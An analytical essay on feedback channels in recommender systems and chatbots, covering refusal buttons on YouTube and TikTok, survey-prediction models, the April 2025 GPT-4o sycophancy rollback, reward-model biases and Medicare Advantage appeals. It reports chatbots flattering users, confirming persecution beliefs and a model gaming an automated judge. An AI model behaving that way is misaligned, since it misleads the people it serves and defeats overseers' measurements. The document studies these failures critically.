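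Still, random assignment makes the comparison between groups fairly trustworthy even if the volunteers were unusual. Also, someone who wants no more war footage is not asking YouTube to protect her from opposing opinions. Even "Don't recommend channel", the button with the narrowest promise, sometimes failed. After people pressed it, the rejected channel's share of later recommendations fell from about 0.4% to 0.1%, and it did not reach zero even within the first week. Mozilla could not rule out that some of these people had gone back to the channel themselves, though it doubted that this explained every case.

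Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) challenge Mozilla's result more strongly in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*. In August 2022 they ran 139 automated accounts, each of which watched 40 videos on one topic, such as the alt-right or criticism of religion. Most of the accounts then repeated a single action up to 40 times to get rid of the topic. Pressing "Not interested" removed 88% of the topic's videos from the homepage on average, more than any other action, while "Don't recommend channel" removed 49%. No action significantly reduced recommendations of the topic beside a playing video, where Mozilla had also found the controls weaker.

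The same button looked nearly useless in one study and very effective in the other, most likely because of what else the accounts did. Mozilla's volunteers used YouTube as they pleased, and those who rejected any videos rejected about five each. Liu and colleagues point out that the volunteers may have kept watching similar videos. The automated accounts refused videos repeatedly and did nothing to suggest they wanted them. The studies also measured different things, since Mozilla compared individual videos and Liu and colleagues counted videos on a topic.

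If this explanation is right, "Not interested" works for unusually patient people. They also have to know about the button, and Liu and colleagues estimated from a survey that 44% of American adults who use YouTube were unaware of it.

### Cloned accounts on TikTok

To isolate the effect of a refusal, a researcher would ideally copy one person's account and have each copy respond differently. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, did this with automated accounts on TikTok. They recorded the data the app sent about one account's viewing, altered it to look as if it came from new accounts, and sent it to TikTok's servers. The new accounts then had the original's viewing history without having watched anything. In a check, four copies received about as many cooking videos as the original account, and considerably more than accounts with no history.

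The main experiment covered cooking, fitness and sports betting, with five runs for each topic. Every run had three phases, and in each phase every account went through 200 videos in TikTok's main feed.

In the first phase, one account searched for the topic and watched 25 of the results. It then watched every video on the topic that appeared in its feed and skipped the others. TikTok personalised the feed quickly. Out of 200 videos, 89 were on the topic when it was cooking, 89 when it was betting and 76 when it was fitness. Accounts that skipped everything received 17 videos about cooking, three about betting and three about fitness.

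In the second phase, clones of that account signalled that they had lost interest, some by skipping every video and others by watching each video on the topic and then marking it "Not Interested". A preliminary test with cooking gives an idea of the difference between the two methods.

| What the account did with cooking videos | Cooking videos in its feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
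| Skipped them | 16% |
| Marked them "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

The lowest figure did not differ significantly from the figure for an account with no personalisation. In the 15 full runs, both methods reduced how much of the topic appeared. Marking videos worked significantly better than skipping them in ten runs and about as well in the other five.

The button worked for the accounts that used it, even though they had watched the unwanted videos first, so a refusal on TikTok can more than cancel a view of the same video. But users have to open the "Share" menu or hold a finger on the video to find "Not Interested", and few people who want to get rid of a video will think to look under "Share".

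In the third phase, half of the clones kept refusing while the others resumed watching videos on the topic. Kaplan and colleagues recorded a relapse when an account that had resumed watching received significantly more of these videos than its twin.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
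| All topics | 11 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

The paper's summary says that many feeds filled up again once accounts "cease to indicate disinterest". That is a little misleading, because all the accounts also started watching every video on the topic, so the experiment cannot show whether a refusal wears off by itself. I also think the lower numbers for betting are weak evidence, because each topic had only five runs.

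Tests with automated accounts are also a poor measure of how well the button serves people. These accounts never liked, shared or commented on a video and never followed anyone. Each had one interest and did not replace it with another, as a person might. They also refused recommendations more persistently than most people would. Kaplan and colleagues accept that a statistically significant reduction may still disappoint a user, so their results do not contradict people who say the button failed them.

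### Why viewing outweighs a refusal

People rarely reject recommendations. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025), which used data from Mozilla's project, found that 60% of users rejected at most one in 1,000 videos they saw, and over 95% rejected at most one in 100. These users had volunteered for a study of unwanted videos, so ordinary users probably reject even fewer.

By contrast, the software collects implicit signals from every video. On the platform studied in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), the average user receives about 400 videos a day. At that rate, someone who refuses one video in 1,000 does so once every two and a half days, while the software records her responses to the other 999.

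Suppose that 50 of those 1,000 videos are about dieting. She finishes 30 of them, skips 19 and marks one "Not interested". Suppose also that the software adds one point to its estimate of her interest for each video she finishes, subtracts half a point for each one she skips and subtracts 20 for a refusal. The total is 30 − 9.5 − 20, or 0.5, so the software still rates her as slightly interested in dieting, even though her refusal counted 20 times as much as a finished video.

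If she had refused two of the videos and skipped 18, the total would have been −19. A button that is easier to reach could therefore make a large difference. With the heaviest users of the controls excluded, Mozilla's one-click button roughly doubled feedback, from 23 to 50 responses per 1,000 videos watched. People who had the button did not watch less. The operator could also leave the button where it is and give each refusal more weight. At 40 points, a single refusal would bring the total to −19.5.

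Rare signals can also have large effects. *Unintended Consequences* describes a campaign that changed at most one in 400 recommendations, yet raised total use by about 2% and night-time use by nearly 15% during the week it ran. The paper suggests that the recommender system itself adapted to the change. An operator could let refusals influence its wider recommendations in the same way.

Some users have given up on buttons and try to steer recommendations through their behaviour. For *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 users of apps such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Some deliberately skipped videos quickly, hoping to see fewer like them, which Li and colleagues call intentional implicit feedback. But a skip meant as feedback looks much the same in the data as one made because the user was getting off a bus.

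### Predicting survey answers

An operator can also ask people what they think without waiting for them to object. *USM* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes short surveys that TikTok places in the feed. One asks whether the user liked a video. Another asks whether the video is suitable for TikTok and, if not, what is wrong with it. To avoid annoying people, TikTok shows surveys on fewer than one in 10,000 video views. It therefore trains a model to predict how each user would answer about each video, and the ranking combines those predictions with others, such as the chance of a like.

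Some people are much more willing to answer surveys than others, which can distort the results. Suppose TikTok surveys 1,000 keen users, half of whom answer, and 1,000 reluctant users, a tenth of whom answer. If 10% of the keen users and 30% of the reluctant ones dislike what they saw, the true dislike rate is 20%. But TikTok receives 50 dislikes in 500 answers from the keen group and 30 in 100 from the reluctant group, for a measured rate of about 13%.

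Yu and colleagues correct for this by estimating each person's chance of answering and weighting each answer by one divided by that chance. An answer from a keen user counts twice and one from a reluctant user counts ten times, so the weighted counts in the example are 400 dislikes out of 2,000, the correct 20%. The method assumes that reluctant users who answer resemble reluctant users who don't, and it can't correct for people who never answer.

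The other distortion comes from what people see, because TikTok has survey answers for only a few views. TikTok trains a "teacher" model on these answers and on what people did after watching, such as reporting the video, to predict the missing answers. It then trains a "student" model on the real answers and the predictions the teacher made with fairly high confidence, and uses the student to rank videos. This still leaves out videos that the ranking never showed to anyone.

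TikTok tested the corrections in randomised comparisons.

| Correction added | Survey answers calling a video inappropriate | Dislikes | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| For who answers | −3.53% | not given | not given |
| For what people see | −1.62% | −2.27% | −1.47% |
| For who answers, on top of what people see | −1.95% | not given | not given |

These changes are small, but they add up to a lot of videos on a service with over a billion users. Correcting for what people see also raised long-term retention by 0.01%, so acting on users' feedback apparently didn't hurt TikTok.

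Researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook, chose their survey question for how well it predicted whether users would come back. *Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 conference paper by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, compared three questions on a large video feed. Some users were asked whether a video was worth their time, others whether it matched their interests, and others how likely they were to return for more posts like it. A model predicting who would come back the next day was 78% accurate without the answers to the last question and 83% accurate with them. Answers to the other two questions made no significant difference.

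Meta then ranked videos partly by the predicted answer to the question about returning. In a 14-day experiment, presses of "Not Interested" fell by 2.6%, reported content fell by 1.36% and sessions per user rose by 0.03%. (The paper also calls these changes percentage points, which seems unlikely for something as rare as a refusal.)

Users benefited by these measures, but a person may expect to return to something she would rather give up. Asking whether a video was worth her time comes closer to capturing that preference. Meta collected answers to both questions and based its ranking on the one that predicted more visits to Meta. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish any effect on users' long-term well-being or value.

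### When a refused topic comes back

TikTok could fairly reply that watching every cooking video shows renewed interest in cooking. Someone who refuses recipes in January may take up baking in June, and permanently blocking cooking videos because she pressed a button once would serve her badly.

The reply is less convincing for sports betting. A person who is trying to stop gambling may watch a betting clip to the end for the same reason she wanted it out of her feed, and TikTok cannot distinguish her from the new baker by viewing time. Searching for the topic would be better evidence that she had changed her mind than watching a video the feed showed her, but even a search may be a lapse. The simplest solution is for TikTok, which already runs surveys, to ask a user before bringing back a topic she has refused. If it wrongly keeps recipes from the baker, she can look them up, but the gambler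 may lose money if it wrongly brings back betting.

She would also need some way to know whether her refusal had worked. At present she can see only her own feed, and cannot compare it with what she would have been shown if she hadn't refused. A better control would show whether it covers a video, a channel or a topic, and for how long. It would keep a list of her refusals that she could edit, and it might show that it had blocked 40 betting videos this month and let through three.

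Participants in *PILOT* (2025), a study of tools for shaping social media feeds, cared less about the number of controls than about whether they could predict what an action would do and see its effect. *Shape Your Feed* (2026) tested a system that offers feedback options tailored to the context alongside fixed ones such as "spam". Users chose the tailored options about three-quarters of the time, and negative feedback fell.

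On YouTube, "Don't recommend channel" is the easiest of the buttons to check, because the user can see whether the channel comes back. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, people who had used it rated its effectiveness 4.1 out of 5. They rated "Not interested" 3.4, although that button had removed far more unwanted videos in the same researchers' test.

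## User ratings as a training signal in ChatGPT

ChatGPT has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under its answers, and in April 2025 OpenAI used those ratings to help train a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Ratings used this way can change the answers everyone gets, whereas pressing "Not interested" on TikTok mainly changes the user's own feed. In principle, this feedback channel is very short, because no clerk has to record a complaint and no manager has to approve each change. OpenAI started withdrawing the new version four days after it began to reach users, because it flattered them.

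### How ratings change a model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its models. A model first learns from a large body of text, and then from examples of good answers. In the next stage, called reinforcement learning, software gives the model prompts, scores its answers, and adjusts it to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI combines several of these scores, called reward signals, based on criteria such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

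Users don't rate the answers ChatGPT produces during training. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about this kind of training, suggests that OpenAI built a second model to predict whether a user would press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Lambert points out in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025) that this is unusual, because such models normally learn from people's choices between two answers, while a thumbs rating concerns only one.

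In a hypothetical example, a man asks whether he should put his savings into a café. One answer warns him that the rent is more than the café is likely to earn, and the other calls his plan inspired. The main reward signal gives the frank answer 8 and the flattering one 6, while their predicted user ratings are 4 and 9, respectively.

| Weight given to user ratings | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
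|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 20% | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 6.4 | 7.2 |

The main signal scores the frank answer higher throughout, but at 40% of the weight it can no longer decide the result. Suppose two separate changes to the training each move 20% of the weight towards pleasing the user. The frank answer still wins if the company tests either change alone, but the model learns to flatter if the company makes both.

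### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Before launch, the new version generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, including those of its behaviour. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Those who got the new version seemed to like it. But some of the expert staff who had spent time talking to the model said that it "felt" slightly off. They raised concerns about its tone and style but did not explicitly mention sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy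 for some time, and its published rules for its models discourage it, but none of the launch tests measured it.

A few testers had a bad feeling about a ChatGPT update that had scored well, and OpenAI had to decide whether to hold it back. The company released the update, mainly because users had responded well to it, and later called this "the wrong call".

Part of the problem was that OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs ratings as one measure. Training had just made the model better at earning thumbs-ups, so a good score on that measure was weak evidence that its answers had improved. This is another case of Goodhart's law, with users' own feedback as the proxy metric.

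| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model was behaving badly, and late that night changed its standing instructions to limit the damage |
| Monday 28 April | Began a return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | Published a first explanation |
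| Friday 2 May | Published a longer one |

By OpenAI's own account, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Lambert called the public backlash huge but reasonable. These complaints contained information that the ratings had lacked. A thumbs-up applies to a single answer, and one warm answer may be pleasant, but people who complained publicly could describe a pattern and compare it with what others had seen.

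In an early assessment, OpenAI said that each of the changes "may have played a part" in the problem. It believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI thought this had probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI did not attribute the problem to thumbs ratings alone. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said more bluntly that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

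Lambert reports that many respected people in the field thought OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose and backed down only because of the reaction. He disagrees, partly because people who shape models' behaviour at several companies had told him they weren't thinking about keeping users hooked. OpenAI's account partly supports him, since rewarding a model for users' approval can make it flattering even if nobody intended that. But the account comes from the company itself, and outsiders cannot repeat the training to check it.

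OpenAI heard its testers and overruled them in favour of the ratings. It also heard the public complaints, and acted on those within days.

### What a thumbs-up measures

Lambert had long wondered who regularly presses thumbs-up. Thumbs-down is easier to understand, because people press it in frustration. Nie, Guan and colleagues at Meta have since described, in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), how they developed 15 versions of a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained smaller models to predict what a user would do after an answer, such as press thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. They concluded that these predictions were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning, because the chatbot could learn to raise its predicted ratings without giving better answers.

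Nie and colleagues found four biases. Users often rate a final answer but not the clarifying question that made it possible, so the predicted ratings favour wordy answers over useful questions. Users also tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common, so a phrase like "have a good night" is partly credited for the rating. The researchers thought this reproduced ChatGPT's problem.

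The third bias is that the ratio of positive to negative ratings varies with what people are doing. If, for example, 90% of ratings are positive in romantic role-play but only 60% are for image requests, a model can predict ratings fairly well by recognising the activity, without judging the quality of any answer. A chatbot trained on those predictions might then score higher by turning romantic. Finally, the predictions depended too much on the mood of earlier messages, so a poor answer could score well because the user had enjoyed the ones before it.

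The paper does not report how large these biases are. They can arise even when users rate carefully and sincerely. For example, a user who presses thumbs-up as she says goodnight may be rating the whole conversation, but the software treats her rating as a judgement of the last message.

Meta also had a failure, with version 12 of its model. An automated judge based on users' conversations preferred it to the previous version in 70.7% of comparisons, while successful versions usually scored between 50% and 65%. A second judge, based on internal conversations, preferred it in only 43.7%. When Meta tested version 12 on real users, engagement fell by 2.9%. Training had fitted the model to the first judge's preferences rather than to those of the users the judge was supposed to represent. Meta now treats an unusually high score, or a wide gap between the two judges, as a warning.

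Meta relied mainly on trained annotators who compared answers for its reward signal, and gave users' ratings a smaller role. The system writes several answers to a real prompt and ranks them, partly by how likely the user is predicted to give a thumbs-up and to continue the conversation. It adds the best answer to the training examples if it scores well enough. The biases in users' ratings can still affect which of the few answers is chosen, but the chatbot has less opportunity to discover new ways of exploiting them.

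This protects Meta's measurements better than it protects users. The company's goal was engagement, and it asked the annotators which answers were more engaging.

### Approval of conversations that may do harm

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined whether users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, approve of conversations that may be bad for them. It looked for three kinds of "disempowerment potential". A conversation might give the user false beliefs about reality, or lead her to hand over to the chatbot either moral judgements or personal decisions and actions. In some conversations Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them. In others it wrote messages to romantic partners that users apparently sent word for word.

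To measure how common this was, the researchers had a Claude model classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in 76 of every 100,000 conversations. But about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

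The evidence on approval comes from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of risk, conversations where the risk was moderate or severe received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average.

The pattern was different when conversations contained signs that harm had already occurred. Approval was still above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they seemed to have acted, or made a moral judgement, against their own values. Users in the second group often expressed regret, for example by saying "it wasn't me" about a message they had sent. A user who has come to believe in a conspiracy sees nothing to regret yet. She has not taken Felstiner and colleagues' first step, recognising that an experience was harmful, so her thumbs-up accurately records her satisfaction.

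The study is limited because each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a franker one. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't, and people looking for reassurance may simply rate more generously. The subject of the conversation does not seem to explain the result, because the researchers found the same pattern in every subject area. They also mostly measured the potential for harm, since they could not see what people did afterwards.

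Above-average approval would matter most if it passed into training, and the same study tested a later stage of that process. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers and collected 32 answers to each. A preference model, which predicts which answers people prefer and supplies a reward signal for training, then selected the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger sets. The share of disempowering answers among those selected did not change substantially as the sets grew, whereas it would have risen if the model had favoured them. Anthropic had trained this preference model to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones, but it neither strongly rewarded disempowering answers nor did much to discourage them.

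### Whether people prefer flattery

Experiments can show more directly how people react to a sycophantic chatbot. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two, with a total of 1,604 participants. In the first, people imagined being in a dispute where readers of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read an AI answer that either took their side or did not. In the second, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

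| Effect of the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the other | Imagined dispute | Own dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the chatbot again | +13% | +13% |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot 6% to 9% more and said they were more likely to come back to it, even though it made them less willing to apologise or put things right.

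The comparison was rather extreme, however, because in the second experiment Cheng and colleagues had instructed the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People may have been avoiding a scolding more than seeking flattery. The experiments also recorded only what people said about returning, not whether they did.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) created four chatbots by giving OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini four different sets of instructions. They had 200 people each discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the chatbots. In a separate test, they measured how often each chatbot still gave the right answer after a simulated user had repeatedly pushed a wrong one.

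| Instructions | Correct under pressure |
|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 81.9% |
| None | 59.6% |
| Be supportive and criticise gently | 44.7% |
| Agree even at the expense of accuracy | 8.7% |

People were least satisfied with the most accurate chatbot, rating it 3.76 out of 5, against 4.41 for the one without special instructions. They also found it less respectful. The two sycophantic chatbots did not score significantly higher than the one without special instructions. In a second study, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written, and the final emails were about equally good whichever chatbot had helped.

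Approval may therefore rise as a frank chatbot becomes more agreeable, then level off. If so, training on ratings would make a model more agreeable but do little to push it into shameless flattery. But only about 50 people discussed policy with each chatbot, so the study could have missed a modest difference. Naveed and Fain also couldn't tell whether people disliked the accurate chatbot because it disagreed or because of how it disagreed. If the problem was how it disagreed, a developer might be able to fix that without making the chatbot less accurate.

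*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a third study, examined the data that developers use to train preference models. The researchers took three public datasets of people's choices between answers and had a language model grade how strongly each answer agreed with the user.

| Collection | Preferred answer agreed more | Equal | Preferred answer agreed less |
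|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid workers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (visitors to a public website) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (people in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

People have a modest preference for agreeable answers, and it was often strongest when the user was right and the answer should have agreed. The collections differed most on mistaken claims about moral or personal matters. For these claims, people in Chatbot Arena preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 23.4 percentage points, while those in Community Alignment preferred the less agreeable answer slightly more often.

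That difference fits the view of the AI researcher John Schulman, whom Lambert quotes, that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer, as visitors to Chatbot Arena do. But this is only a hint, because the collections differ in other ways too, and the overall preference for agreement was largest in HH-RLHF.

These results suggest that human feedback does not always teach flattery. They are weaker evidence about thumbs ratings, because a person rating a single flattering answer has no frank answer beside it to give them some reason to distrust the flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that a model can become sycophantic without any user ratings. Placing a description of the user just before her question increased inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points across 14 models. Automated judges told to reward qualities such as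 empathy and supportiveness also increased it, by about three points in the one small model tested.

### The protest when GPT-4o was withdrawn

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and removed the older model for most users. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) reports that thousands of people posted protests and petitions within hours. People complained that OpenAI had taken away a model they found warm, and within days the company brought GPT-4o back as an option. It had given way just as quickly in April, when others complained that the model was too eager to please.

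Lai studied 1,482 English posts made on X over nine days with the hashtag #keep4o. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work. Many users also objected to having no choice. But the posts came from only 381 accounts, an average of almost four each. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users that spring and warned that no single default could suit them all.

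Users outside this small number of accounts may also have been unhappy, since Lai looked at one hashtag on one site and most people who are unhappy with a system never complain publicly. When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's final retirement from ChatGPT, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. It also said that it had earlier restored the model after feedback from "a subset of Plus and Pro users", who pay for the service.

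The 0.1% figure is a better guide to how many people preferred GPT-4o than the number of angry posts, but it is probably too low, because users had to select the model themselves and few people change a default. Willison (2025) illustrates this with figures from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Before GPT-5, fewer than 1% of free users and 7% of Plus users used a more powerful "reasoning" model on a given day. Afterwards, 7% and 24% did. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is probably several hundred thousand people.

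OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, despite what Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described as another revolt. This time the company overruled the protesters, but it said their feedback had shaped the personality of two later models and led to controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

The campaign to save GPT-4o continued. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 posts by theme and found that 15% were about people's experiences with GPT-4o, 11% about collective action, and 10% about users' rights and the governance of AI. In October, an article by the Chinese outlet QbitAI, *Eight months after its removal, the campaign to save GPT-4o continues* (2026), described a supporter's proposal that OpenAI publish the trained model so that others could run it.

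Some of this may have little to do with GPT-4o in particular, as people may be defending whichever model they have got used to. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of successive GPT models, disputes the protesters' claim that the newer ones had lost their empathy. And when OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 in November 2026, fans of that model said its replacement was worse (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*). Wanting to keep a familiar model is legitimate, especially for people who have built their work around it, but it is not evidence that the old model was better.

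How much it matters whether complainers are typical depends on the complaint. In April, OpenAI's staff could confirm that the model was flattering people by reading its answers, so a handful of complaints would have been enough. In August, the question was what hundreds of millions of people preferred, which a survey of randomly chosen users could have answered but posts from volunteers could not, however many there were. The protest was still good evidence that a sudden withdrawal had hurt some people, and OpenAI did not need a majority to act on that.

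### Changes to OpenAI's launches

After the April update, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its staff's impressions and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

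The first promise is the most important, because under it the testers' doubts could have stopped the April release. Volunteers are a weaker safeguard, since people who sign up to try a new model may be no more typical of users than people who protest about an old one.

OpenAI initially did poorly on its promise to communicate better. Three months later, one of the users in Lai's sample complained that losing GPT-4o "without prior notice" had been a huge blow to their business. OpenAI did better in 2026, when it announced the final retirement 15 days ahead and explained its reasons. According to OpenAI's help pages, business and education customers had until 3 April to move their customised chatbots. Most versions of GPT-4o remain available to software developers until 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

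Sycophancy has not gone away. Without special instructions, the newer OpenAI model that Naveed and Fain tested agreed with the user's stated opinion 72% to 80% of the time on three sets of questions where 50% would have been neutral. It is a small model, and ChatGPT's main models may behave differently. On one of those sets, instructions to put accuracy first reduced agreement from 71.7% to 54.8%. OpenAI could add similar instructions to ChatGPT, but its satisfaction scores would fall if its users are like the people in the experiment.

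## Insurance denials that few Medicare patients appeal

Unlike the GPT-4o users who could only protest when OpenAI withdrew the model, older Americans have a legal right to a hearing when their health insurer refuses to pay for treatment. But in 2024, they and their doctors appealed only about one in nine refusals.

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. Members can choose traditional Medicare, in which the government pays for their care directly, or Medicare Advantage, in which it pays a private insurer to cover them. Nearly everyone in Medicare Advantage needs prior authorization for some services, meaning the insurer must approve the care before it will pay. Insurers mostly require this for expensive services, such as hospital stays, chemotherapy and stays in skilled nursing facilities, where people recover after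 leaving hospital.

If the insurer refuses, the patient or her doctor can ask it to reconsider. If it stands by its refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. If the insurer stops paying for a nursing stay already under way, the patient instead appeals to a Quality Improvement Organization, an outside body that reviews such decisions, and can ask it to look again if she loses. In either case, she can then appeal to an administrative law judge and after that to the Medicare Appeals Council. She can normally go to court only after completing these appeals.

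### Requests, denials and appeals in 2024

The newest full set of figures comes from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). KFF, a health policy research organisation, used data that insurers must submit to the government. The table adds approximate numbers of appeals, calculated from KFF's percentages.

| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | Number | Share |
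|---|---|---|
| Requests for prior authorization | 52.8 million | |
| Denied in full or in part | 4.1 million | 7.7% of requests |
| Appealed to the insurer | about 470,000 | 11.5% of denials |
| Overturned in full or in part | about 380,000 | 80.7% of appeals |

These figures cover all denials, including those made without software. Insurers do not report how they reached each decision, though a bill in Congress would require them to publish how many requests they approve or deny with the help of technology such as AI. The data also don't distinguish a refused scan from a refused month in a nursing facility.

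Comparing insurers by their denial rates can mislead. UnitedHealth Group refused 12.8% of requests and Elevance only 4.2%, but Elevance received three requests per member and UnitedHealth one. Both therefore issued about 13 denials for every 100 members. The share of denials that people appealed ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that in 2025 the largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of non-urgent requests and overturned 67% of appealed denials. Appeals did not necessarily become less successful, because the new figures leave out smaller insurers and urgent requests and are weighted by number of members. Insurers did not have to publish how many appeals they received, so the share of denials appealed is unknown.

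### What an overturn rate can prove

An insurer can lose four-fifths of its appeals without being wrong in most of its denials, because the overturn rate covers only the denials that people appealed.

Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, patients appeal 100, and reviewers overturn 80. If the reviewers decided every appeal correctly, 80 of the appealed denials were wrong and 20 were right. Any number of the other 900 could also have been wrong, so the total number of wrong denials is between 80 and 980.

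If people appeal a share *a* of denials and win a share *o* of those appeals, the wrongful share of all denials lies between *a* × *o* and *a* × *o* + (1 − *a*). That range is 8% to 98% when *a* is 10% and *o* is 80%, and 9% to 98% with KFF's figures for 2024. The range is as wide as the share of denials that nobody appealed, so a change in the overturn rate moves it but doesn't narrow it.

Patients don't appeal at random, so we can't assume that unappealed denials resemble appealed ones. The two invented insurers below publish identical figures.

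| Per 1,000 denials | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 200 | 900 |
| Wrong denials appealed and overturned | 80 | 80 |
| Correct denials appealed and upheld | 20 | 20 |
| Share appealed | 10% | 10% |
| Overturn rate | 80% | 80% |

At insurer A, people can tell when they have a good case, and 40% of those with wrong denials appeal. At insurer B, most patients are too ill or too discouraged to appeal, and only 9% of those with wrong denials do. Both patterns are plausible. Doctors with little time probably pick the appeals they expect to win, which makes the overturn rate higher than the error rate. But the frailest patients may have strong cases that nobody appeals.

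The lower bound is also less certain than it looks. If a surgeon's office forgets to attach a scan, the insurer may deny the request, correctly on the evidence it has, then approve it on appeal once the scan arrives. KFF gives missing documents as one possible explanation for the high overturn rate. If missing documents accounted for half of the 80 successful appeals, the minimum number of wrong decisions would fall from 80 to 40. Those patients would still have waited for care, and an insurer whose forms regularly confuse surgeons ought to fix them.

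Overturn rates also depend on the rules for appeals. In Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, private insurers overturned 47% of appealed denials in 2025, compared with 67% in Medicare Advantage. According to KFF, the health department's inspector general has suggested that Medicare Advantage insurers may look harder at the first appeal because any denial they uphold automatically goes to outside review. This incentive applies only once a patient has appealed.

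Reviewing a random sample of denials avoids the bias that comes from looking only at those patients appeal. The inspector general published such a review in 2022, covering denials that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers issued during one week of June 2019. Of the refused prior authorization requests, 13% met Medicare's coverage rules. That rate is much nearer the bottom of the range than the top, but if it held in 2024, it would mean over 500,000 wrong denials that year. The sample is old, and the review did not separate automated decisions from others.

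In 2024, about 380,000 denials were reversed out of 52.8 million requests, or 0.7%. A manager who counts errors only through complaints could conclude that the system gets more than 99% of its decisions right. That calculation treats all 3.6 million denials that nobody appealed as correct.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

The best-known dispute about software in these decisions concerns nH Predict, a tool used by naviHealth, part of UnitedHealth Group. It compares a patient with a database of earlier patients to estimate how long she will stay in a nursing facility, how much therapy she will have, how much she will recover, and what help she will need after she leaves.

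Patients and families sued in November 2023. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth used these predictions in place of doctors' judgement to cut off payment. They say the company set targets for keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length and disciplined employees who departed from the predictions. They also allege that the company knew the tool had a "90% error rate" and relied on only about 0.2% of patients appealing.

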